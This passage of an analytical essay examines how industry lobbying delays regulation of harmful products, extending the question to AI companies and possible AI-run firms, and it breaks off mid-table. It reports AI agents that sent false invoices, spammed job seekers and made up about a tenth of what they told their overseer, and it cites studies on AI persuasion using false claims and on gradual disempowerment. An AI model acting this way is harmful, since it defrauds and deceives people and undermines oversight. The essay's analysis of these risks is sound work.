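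The obstacles that stopped pre-emption also make strict federal rules hard to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Democrats will hold 56 seats. Trump, who opposes regulating AI, can veto whatever passes. Industry donors do not need to persuade a majority of Congress, because 41 senators or the president can stop a bill. Some of the delay will therefore come from American institutions and Trump's own views, as with the Kids Online Safety Act.

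### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta made an agreement with Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government can't enforce it in court.

Like the voluntary schemes of tobacco companies and Meta, the accord could help hold off binding rules, since members of Congress can now argue that the companies are already under supervision. The companies signed it at the end of a quarter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record amounts on lobbying. But no binding federal law was close to passing in September, so the accord did not clearly delay one. It might help a later law pass, because companies that already pay for audits have less reason to oppose a rule requiring them.

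### The cost of fifty different laws

Companies that want a single federal law have a reasonable complaint about conflicting state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, points to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also argues that differing rules cost small companies the most, because they have fewer lawyers.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from businesses adopting AI faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

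The argument about small companies applies better to some laws than to others. Colorado's original law covered businesses that used AI as well as those that developed it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly cover the largest developers, and Utah's bill put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These laws would have little effect on a startup that uses another company's model. Complying with several similar transparency laws would also be cheap for large developers, since one safety plan could satisfy most of them.

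Alan Butler of EPIC accepts that one national standard would be useful but wants Congress to match the strongest state laws. Fiefia thinks states should experiment so Congress can copy what works. Neither approach would give the industry the benefit of weak federal rules replacing stronger state laws.

### Information and capture

Lobbyists also defend their work as a way to inform lawmakers who know little about AI. Critics fear that it leads to regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Companies might do this by flooding officials with technical material that nobody else can check.

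For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

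This result also weakens the claim that corporate lobbying is especially informative, at least in public comments. But citations measure only some of the information in a comment. An AI company's most useful knowledge may be its own test results, which it can describe without citing anyone. The study also can't cover private meetings, where a company can make claims that its critics never get to answer.

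Companies that want regulation have also been accused of capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt startups. The idea is plausible, since Philip Morris supported the tobacco law of 2009 while its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so a law requiring them adds little to its costs and may add more to those of a less careful rival.

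The exemptions for smaller developers are evidence against Sacks's theory, but they may not last. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold based on model size will eventually cover smaller companies, because today's most advanced models soon become ordinary. Sincere concern could also explain Anthropic's position, since its founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety before there were any such laws to exploit. A harder test would be whether the company supports rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals.

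Ball doubts that a central government regulator would work well. His plan is for the government to license private bodies, which would certify AI developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. The plan could produce rules faster than Congress does, but it would also weaken lawsuits, one of the few things that ended the delay in correcting harms from tobacco and social media.

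### Waiting for more evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for stronger evidence can cause delay. Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards harms that have already happened and are easy to measure, and that companies control much of it.

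In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Under a rule that requires evidence before action, a company benefits from keeping quiet, much as Ethyl benefited from Kehoe's rule when nobody studied lead.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. They answer the objection that these would burden developers by saying that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most expensive ones. They also address the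 fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later, replying that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

Casper and colleagues also accuse the AI industry of copying the tobacco industry. They print statements from a 1965 hearing on smoking, a 1990 paper against climate action and Lofgren's letter, with the subjects blacked out, and invite the reader to guess which is which. The statements are strikingly similar, but this proves little, because a call for more evidence can be a good argument when strong evidence doesn't yet exist. It was a bad argument about cigarettes because such evidence already existed. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for more evidence as part of one camp.

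Some people who argue that AI regulation should wait for more evidence have money at stake. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kind of regulation until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that it did not list. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

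Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more serious objection. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can estimate it meaningfully without past cases to calibrate against. This is a strong argument against costly restrictions on AI development, and it counts against the parts of SB 1047 that depended on catastrophic risk. It is much weaker against the RAISE Act, whose incident reports would give researchers some of the data that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

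## Economic models and statistical studies of political spending

In every case from leaded gasoline to AI, industry money was only one of several possible causes of delay. Economists have modeled how companies gain political power and what limits it. Economists and political scientists have also used records of donations, lobbying and legislation to estimate what the money buys. Published estimates of the return on lobbying range from about 140% to 22,000%, mostly because of different assumptions about what Congress would have done without the lobbying.

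### Small groups against large ones

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. People who help to win a political fight spend their own time or money, but everyone on their side shares the gain, including those who did nothing. Each person's share is tiny in a large group, so most people leave the work to others, while one member of a small group may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

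*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites a government estimate that American sugar policy transferred $1.1 billion a year from consumers to producers around 1990. Spread over 250 million Americans, that cost each person $4.40 a year. If 10,000 growers and processors shared it equally, each would gain $110,000. A grower might well hire a lobbyist to protect that much income, while few consumers would write to Congress to save $4.40.

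Olson's theory fits leaded gasoline well. A child lost a few IQ points, no parent could see the loss, and Ethyl had nearly its whole business at stake. The theory fits tobacco less well, because smokers also had a large stake: about half of long-term smokers die from smoking. Smokers had other reasons not to organise. They did not know which of them would fall ill, many did not believe the warnings, and those who did fall ill had little time left to campaign.

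Large groups can overcome this problem. Olson pointed out that unions and professional bodies attract members with private benefits, such as insurance, and can then lobby for all of them. In the cases of lead and tobacco, the public did better once another party with a large stake took its side. General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, and the states wanted to recover the medical costs of smoking.

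George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit and give politicians votes and money in return. They seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors and limits on substitutes, such as the laws against margarine that the butter industry wanted. Innospec made a crude attempt to limit a substitute when it paid to make a rival additive fail its trial in Iraq. In Stigler's theory, an industry stops seeking favours when another would cost more than it is worth. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, added in 1976 that politicians limit favours too, because each additional favour to producers loses more votes among consumers. A politician who wants to stay in office therefore gives the industry less than it asks for.

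Stigler mainly explained how industries obtain rules. A company already selling a harmful product usually needs only to block a rule, which is easier.

### The Medici vicious circle

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which a company uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. Market power drives the cycle because it gives a company both the means to influence politics and a stronger motive to do so. A dominant company has high profits, and it can credibly hint at well-paid jobs for officials who leave government, since it will probably still exist when they do. For this reason, such a hint from JPMorgan Chase was worth more during the financial crisis than one from Citigroup. A dominant company also has more to lose if politicians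 turn against it. According to ProMarket, a blog that Zingales helps to edit, a firm in a competitive market has little spare profit to spend on politics.

One of his examples is the East India Company, which in 1600 received a 15-year monopoly on England's trade with Asia. It lobbied, paid bribes and lent money to the Treasury to have the monopoly extended, and it bought out a competitor that Parliament had chartered. It kept the monopoly until 1813 for most goods and until 1833 for tea.

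Zingales thinks forces outside the market can break the circle. Whether the circle develops depends on independent courts and prosecutors, a free press, campaign finance law and how voters feel about big business. The United States had something close to it in the late nineteenth century, and undoing it took about four decades of reform, including a ban on corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, a stronger antitrust law in 1914 and the break-up of large banks in the 1930s. New technology can also break the circle. Blockbuster's network of video rental shops kept competitors out until people could watch films over the internet.

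This theory is stated in words, with no estimate of how strong the circle is. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2023), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested one part of it by matching American mergers to lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. Mergers were associated with more lobbying, and there was some evidence of more campaign contributions too. This is consistent with the theory's claim that market power leads to political activity. But merging companies may also lobby more because they need officials to approve the merger, and the finding does not show that the lobbying made them richer.

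### A loop with a limit

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, turned the circle into a mathematical model and found that it stops growing at a certain point. Two firms compete, and one has better technology. A self-interested official can set a technical standard that only the leading firm meets, which shuts the other firm out. The leader then pays the official a share, *ρ*, of what this protection is worth:

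payment = *ρ* × (profit as a monopolist − profit with a competitor).

If *ρ* is near zero, the industry has all the bargaining power, as in Stigler's theory. If it is near one, the official takes nearly everything.

At first the loop runs as Zingales describes. The leader improves its technology, buys protection that shuts out its competitor, and extends its lead. But a firm that is far ahead gains little from protection. Suppose the leader would earn 100 as a monopolist and 60 with a competitor, and pays the official a quarter of the difference, or 10, for protection. After several improvements it would earn 120 as a monopolist and 110 with a competitor, so the payment falls to 2.5. If the official withdraws protection for one period, the competitor can catch up a little, which might raise the next payment to 5, so a patient official would give up 2.5 now to get 5 later.

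The leader can foresee this, so it stops investing just before it would lose its protection. The market is then left permanently with a protected monopolist and outdated technology. Callander and colleagues see some of this in the history of the American telephone company AT&T. In 1913 it settled an antitrust dispute by accepting regulation, which in practice protected its monopoly, and it underinvested in its network for about the next fifty years. Mobile phones were ready in the early 1970s, but regulators did not approve them until 1983, and then licensed two providers in each area.

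The limit in this model probably does not apply to most harmful products. It exists because better technology makes protection less valuable to the leading firm. A cigarette company needs protection from bans, taxes and lawsuits, which better technology does not make less threatening. As its sales grow, it has more to lose from a correction, so it would be willing to pay officials more, and they would not have the model's reason to withdraw their help. However, the model assumes that the same official always stays in power, while real elections can remove a company's political allies however much it pays them.

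### Why companies don't spend more

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics if it bought so much. Candidates and parties spent about $200 million that year, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake. Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same puzzle in the 2000 elections. Defence contractors and their employees gave candidates and parties $13.2 million, about one dollar for every $10,000 of defence contracts.

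Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry changed enough votes in 1985 to save the sugar subsidy, which was worth more than $5 billion over five years. If so, each dollar returned about $26,000. They doubt that such returns are common, because if they were, other companies would donate until the returns fell. But 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, and the average corporate committee gave a legislator $1,400, when the legal limit was $10,000. They conclude that people mostly donate because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might support a charity.

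Their argument is strong evidence against the idea that donations generally buy policy cheaply, but weaker evidence that corporate money has little influence, since most donations came from individuals and companies spend more on lobbying than on donations. It also predates the 2010 court rulings that led to super PACs, and Reynolds alone later gave one of them $10 million in a single election. Comparing donations with everything at stake also exaggerates the puzzle of why donations are so small. The government would buy weapons whether or not contractors donated, so a donation could at most affect which weapons it bought and from whom.

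Zingales offers two other answers to Tullock. A company may need to spend very little because the public is badly organised, or officials may do what it wants without being paid because they hope to work in the industry one day. He writes that nobody would measure the Mafia's influence by the size of its bribes, and suggests judging companies' power by what they get rather than what they spend. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since a lobbying budget of any size can count as a sign of power. Callander and colleagues suggest that some companies have stopped lobbying because their competitors have gone and they no longer need protection.

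### Donations and votes on tobacco

Studies of whether tobacco donations change votes in Congress contradict each other. In 2004 the political scientist John Wright analysed votes on tobacco from 1980 to 2000 and found that donations had little effect once he accounted for members' ideology and their constituents' interests. The same year, the public health researchers Douglas Luke and Melissa Krauss analysed votes from 1997 to 2000 and found that members who had received more tobacco money sided with the industry more often, even after accounting for party and home state.

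They disagree partly because companies choose which legislators to fund. If 40 of 100 legislators have always supported tobacco and the companies donate only to those 40, donations will predict every vote perfectly without having changed any. Party and home state capture only some of what makes a legislator friendly to tobacco, so Luke and Krauss may have credited the money with votes that the companies would have got anyway. Wright could have made the opposite mistake. Researchers usually measure a legislator's ideology from past votes, and if earlier donations influenced those votes, adjusting for ideology removes part of the effect he was trying to measure.

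Other studies tend to support Wright. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that donations buy votes. In their own analysis, the relationship between donations and votes mostly disappeared once they controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between constituencies. But that method can't detect the effect of money that helped a friendly candidate win the seat.

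Newer research has the same difficulty. According to *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024), Gao and Huang (2024) found that members of Congress who receive large donations from carbon-emitting companies are more likely to cast climate-sceptical votes. Those companies, too, presumably prefer to give to members who already agree with them.

None of these studies provides much evidence about added delay, because they cover only measures that came to a vote. They would leave out a bill that a committee chairman quietly shelved for ten years without a vote.

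### A 22,000% return

In October 2004 Congress let American multinationals bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz used audited tax disclosures in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* and found that companies saved more than $220 for every dollar they had spent lobbying for this tax holiday. The 93 companies in the sample spent $283 million and saved over $62 billion, according to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

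This design measures the benefit unusually well, but the 22,000% return is correct only if Congress would never have passed the tax holiday without the lobbying. If the lobbying had raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, the companies' expected gain would have been 1% of $62 billion, or $620 million. That is about $2.20 per dollar spent, a hundredth of the published figure. The companies would have broken even with an increase of less than half a point. The lobbying was therefore almost certainly a good investment, but the 22,000% figure doesn't measure how much the lobbying influenced Congress.

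The estimated savings are also probably too high. Many of these companies would have left their profits abroad rather than pay 35%, so they did not save the full difference.

Companies that spent over $1 million on lobbying earned an even higher return, 24,300%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009). This is probably because bigger companies both lobbied more and had more money abroad, rather than because returns grow with spending. Alexander and colleagues found that a company's size and industry best predicted how much it brought home. Stephen Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because it is usually impossible to estimate the benefit of lobbying directly. He and his colleagues had also picked a campaign that won, while a fair average would include all the money companies spent lobbying for tax breaks they never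 got.

### Small effects on energy laws

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied policies that failed as well as those that became law. She collected all 538 energy policies proposed in Congress in 2007 and 2008, apart from those in spending bills, and tracked each one from bill to bill. A tax credit for solar power, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4%. Another 387, or 72%, never reached the floor of the House or the Senate, so a study of floor votes would have missed them.

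The energy industry spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years. Kang estimated that this spending changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. A group would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points, even if nobody lobbied on the other side. Opposing groups cancelled out about a fifth of each other's direct effect. The average return was still 137–152%, because a policy was worth more than $500 million on average to the group that cared about it. At $500 million, a 1.2-point change is worth $6 million.

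These figures depend heavily on a model. Companies report their total lobbying but not how much they spent on each policy. Kang therefore sorted the largest spenders into four groups (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and assumed that each spends on a policy until another dollar would bring exactly one dollar of expected benefit. If companies lobby out of habit, or because their lobbyists oversell what they can do, the estimates could be badly wrong. The model also does not treat environmental groups as serious players.

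A more important omission for the question of delay is that Kang measured only whether policies passed after somebody had proposed them. If a company deterred a legislator from writing a bill, the resulting delay would not appear in her data. In a plain-language summary, Kang acknowledges that the mere presence of these lobbyists in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda, and she leaves their influence on the content of bills to future research.

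### The Waxman–Markey bill

The most direct estimate of harm from lobbying concerns a climate bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two Democratic congressmen. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in the summer of 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

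The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode needed to know which companies expected to gain from the bill and which expected to lose. They didn't trust the companies' public statements, so they used a betting market on whether the United States would adopt such a scheme. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors thought the bill would hurt it. Meng and Rode compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying, and used a game-theory model to infer how effective the lobbying had been.

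EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports an estimate that the Waxman–Markey bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without lobbying and a 42% chance with it. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers' spending was more effective. According to Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, the figure of about $60 billion is 13% of the $467 billion in worldwide damage that earlier research had attributed to the bill's failure.

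On these estimates, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. If lobbying never helped the bill to pass, there is only about a 22% chance (13/58) that lobbying made the difference. Meng lists other reasons for the failure. The Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote after Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing.

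The estimate also covers only one bill, and share prices can show what investors expected but not whether they were right. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better organised or better informed, or may also have lobbied on related issues, but the study lacked the data to tell which explanation was correct. Another possibility is that the losers had an easier task.

### The advantage of the status quo

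Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues were more sceptical about the influence of money in their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They studied 98 randomly selected issues. Kang notes that they identified these by interviewing lobbyists and followed them from 1999 to 2002. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. Whether a side wanted to change policy mattered far more. After four years, policy had stayed the same on roughly 60% of the issues.

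Resources were a weak predictor of outcomes, partly because both sides often included rich organisations. A drug company might oppose an insurer, each with patient groups and small businesses as allies. Baumgartner and colleagues also warned that existing policy may favour the wealthy because of fights they won long ago. A side can therefore benefit from money spent decades earlier, but this would show up in a four-year study only as a win for the status quo.

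This matters a great deal for harmful products, because a company that already sells one starts on the side that usually wins and only has to block new legislation. An American bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, and then past the president. Suppose there are five stages and the bill has an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If supporters make one stage certain, the chance rises to 41%, but if opponents block the bill at one stage, it falls to zero. Opponents can therefore concentrate their money on the stage where blocking is easiest, such as a committee with a friendly chairman.

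If most proposals fail whether or not anyone spends money against them, corrections would often arrive late even without an industry campaign. In the *T*/(1 − *d*) model of delay, this lengthens *T* but does not by itself raise *d*. Baumgartner's finding therefore undermines the argument that an industry must have bought its victories because it kept winning. Money could still have mattered a lot in the minority of fights where change was close, such as the McCain tobacco bill, which fell three votes short.

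Supporters of a correction also have an advantage, because they need to win only once. After a law passes, the industry has to get through the same stages to repeal it. Neither Ethyl nor the tobacco companies persuaded Congress to undo the main laws against them, although companies can still fight the detailed rules in court.

### Diminishing returns, and what they mean for delay

The evidence mostly points to diminishing returns, meaning each additional dollar buys less influence than the last. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* reports that Meng and Rode found this for both winners and losers. Diminishing returns would also help solve Tullock's puzzle. A company might get back $10 for each dollar of its first million but only 90 cents for each dollar of its second. It would stop after the first million, leaving it with a small budget and a very high average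 return. Kang's results also show diminishing returns, but they are not independent evidence, because she assumed that companies stop spending when the last dollar just pays for itself.

Investors also seem to think the spending is worthwhile at current levels. When Congress tightened its lobbying rules in 2007, the shares of companies that lobbied heavily for their size fell the most, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. At very high levels, the return might turn negative if voters notice the spending, as may have happened to the AI industry in the 2026 elections.

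But even if each additional dollar reduces a bill's chance of passing by less than the last, the delay it adds may not shrink. If supporters reintroduce a bill in every two-year Congress and it has the same chance *p* of passing each time, it will take 2/*p* years on average to pass. The table uses invented figures in which each additional $10 million spent per Congress reduces that chance by less than the last.

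| Spending against the bill per Congress | Chance of passing | Average wait | Added by the last $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20 years | |
| $10 million | 7% | 28.6 years | 8.6 years |
| $20 million | 5% | 40 years | 11.4 years |
| $30 million | 4% | 50 years | 10 years |

The third $10 million lowers the chance of passing by only a third as much as the first, but it adds slightly more delay, because losing a percentage point adds much more delay when the chance is already low. At Kang's average of 8.4%, losing 1.2 points would lengthen the wait from about 24 years to 28, while at 50% the same loss would add about five weeks. Political spending may therefore cause the most delay early on, when few legislators support a correction, even though that is also when it appears to have the least effect.

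Real bills don't have a constant chance of passing. Evidence accumulates, governments change, and a near miss can either build momentum or exhaust a bill's supporters. If the Waxman–Markey bill had come back in every Congress with the odds that Meng and Rode estimated, it would have taken only about a year longer to pass, on average. But the Democrats lost the House in November 2010, and Congress has not passed a national cap on emissions since.

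These returns also cover only lobbying and donations, not lawsuits, sponsored research or suppressed evidence. Zingales cites research showing that DuPont hid information and relied on trade secret law, and so put off liability for polluting the water near its West Virginia factory by more than 30 years.

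## Whether AI-run firms could entrench themselves before correction

People run all the companies described so far. In an AI-run firm, AI systems would make most operating and strategic decisions, including those on political spending. No large firm is known to work this way as of late 2026. The worry is that such a firm could grow so fast that it became too powerful to correct before anyone had shown its product to be harmful.

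### How close firms are to running themselves

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has handed more of management to AI than most firms have. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and one instruction, to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent of $7,500 a month accounts for about half of that. Luna also approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop.

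People still make some of the important decisions in Andon's businesses, although its co-founder describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker was late for about 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after researchers asked it to look up the policy and assess the worker. Human staff then made the final decision, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer.

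The company's café in Stockholm has done no better. In its first weeks it took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, partly on 3,000 rubber gloves (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Over the summer its AI manager stopped ordering fresh food because pastries were going to waste. In November customers were still leaving hungry and the café had not made a profit, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*.

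Agents with less supervision have behaved worse. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours the agents earned nothing. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. Three days is too short to build most businesses, so the test is better evidence of the agents' conduct than of their commercial ability. The journalist Evan Ratliff gave agents more time when he staffed a start-up almost entirely with them. By May 2026 it had an app with some users but no income. He estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was made up, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*.

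Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *MiniCorp* that today's agents are mainly built to complete tasks that people give them. They attribute this partly to a lack of training data, because companies rarely release records that connect their decisions to the results. They built a simulated online retailer in which agents hold permanent jobs and compete with rivals that react to them. The simulator can replay the same situation with a different decision, which is impossible with a real company's records. If such data turn out to be realistic enough to train on, agents could improve quickly, so their failures in 2026 are a poor guide to how well they will perform in 2030.

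Anthropic is automating from the other direction, starting with a large business that people control. Its Claude models wrote 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, and its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But its seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company could automate nearly all its work without becoming an AI-run firm, as long as its owners still decided its strategy and politics.

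### The argument for entrenchment

The argument starts from how fast these companies grow. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, about 12 times its 2024 revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, and press reports put it at more than $40 billion by August 2026. Annualised rates like these are unaudited, and the part-year figures in a prospectus normally are too.

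Corrections are much slower. The quickest in the earlier cases, the American ban on CFC spray cans, came a little over four years after the first evidence. A firm that quadrupled every year would be 256 times as large after four years. Anthropic can't grow that much, because its revenue would reach about $17 trillion, a seventh of the world's current output. Its growth is already slowing, from about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. But a firm that started with $10 million in revenue could grow 256-fold and still be smaller than OpenAI is now.

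AI could also make political work cheaper. The roughly 170,000 form letters against the menthol rule were easy to sort because they were nearly identical, but a language model could make such letters harder to sort by wording each one differently. Cheaper legal work would let a firm challenge more rules, though it would also help the firm's opponents. If AI had cut the cost of Rose Cipollone's case against the cigarette companies from millions of dollars to $100,000, her lawyer's share of the original award would have covered it.

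In the last step, governments come to depend on the firms. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because governments and businesses need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems do most of the work, that need disappears, and people have less money and leverage to exert influence through votes, strikes and purchases. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

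The paper also describes a similar revenue loop across the whole economy, in which companies that profit from replacing workers with AI use some of their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies make them richer. It cites the tobacco industry as one example of economic power used this way. The loop can arise without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

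Governments have protected a harmful industry because they needed its money, as the states did over Philip Morris's appeal bond. No large government depends on AI companies' money in this way yet. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so it had little profit to tax. Dependence on its services is closer to developing than dependence on its taxes. More than half of the 500 largest American companies each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). Most of them could probably switch to a competitor if a government shut Anthropic down, so this kind of dependence protects the industry more than any one firm.

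In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He rates the political influence of AI companies as "reversible", but society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse. He thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could prove that its developer had deleted every copy.

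These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that a firm could entrench itself without staying powerful forever. It would only have to delay a correction until something irreversible had happened, and a few years might be enough.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can do political work better than people. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

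The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Ordinary people recruited online trailed the AI systems by 8.2 points.

A second experiment tested why the AI systems were more persuasive than the human debaters. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters, letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over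 them disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A company with a bad case might therefore lose little by inventing evidence, unless someone exposed it.

The other two experiments used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI systems beat them by 5.9 points on policy. Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

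Most of this persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on donations either. A firm would have to keep repeating its message to people willing to read it. The researchers paid their participants, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would give to a company's campaign.

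An AI company might not have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can choose which positions their models argue for. A company could use this to defend its own interests, though the experiments don't show that any company has done so. The researchers also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer opponents.

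The experiments don't show that AI can persuade a senator or a judge. Much of the delay in the earlier cases came from committees, agencies and courts, whose members hear from both sides and have their own advisers.

### When the added delay grows

In the earlier model, the lag is *T*/(1 − *d*), and each year of spending adds a fixed delay, *d*. In the extension below, that delay grows with the firm. Both models are only illustrations and use invented numbers.

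Each year brings the correction one year closer, minus the *d* years that the firm's spending adds. Suppose that *d* starts at 0.1 and grows at a continuous rate *g*, because the firm spends a constant share of its growing revenue on politics. After *t* years, *d* has become 0.1*e*^(*gt*), and the correction's total progress is

*t* − 0.1(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)/*g*.

Progress stops when *d* reaches 1. After that, each year of spending adds more than a year of delay, and the correction moves further away. For any starting value of *d* below 1, the most progress the correction can ever make is

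(ln(1/*d*) − 1 + *d*)/*g* years,

which is about 1.4/*g* when *d* starts at 0.1. If the correction needs more than this, it never arrives. The table assumes that it would take 10 years without opposition.

| Continuous growth rate (*g*) | Growth per year | Most progress possible | Correction arrives after |
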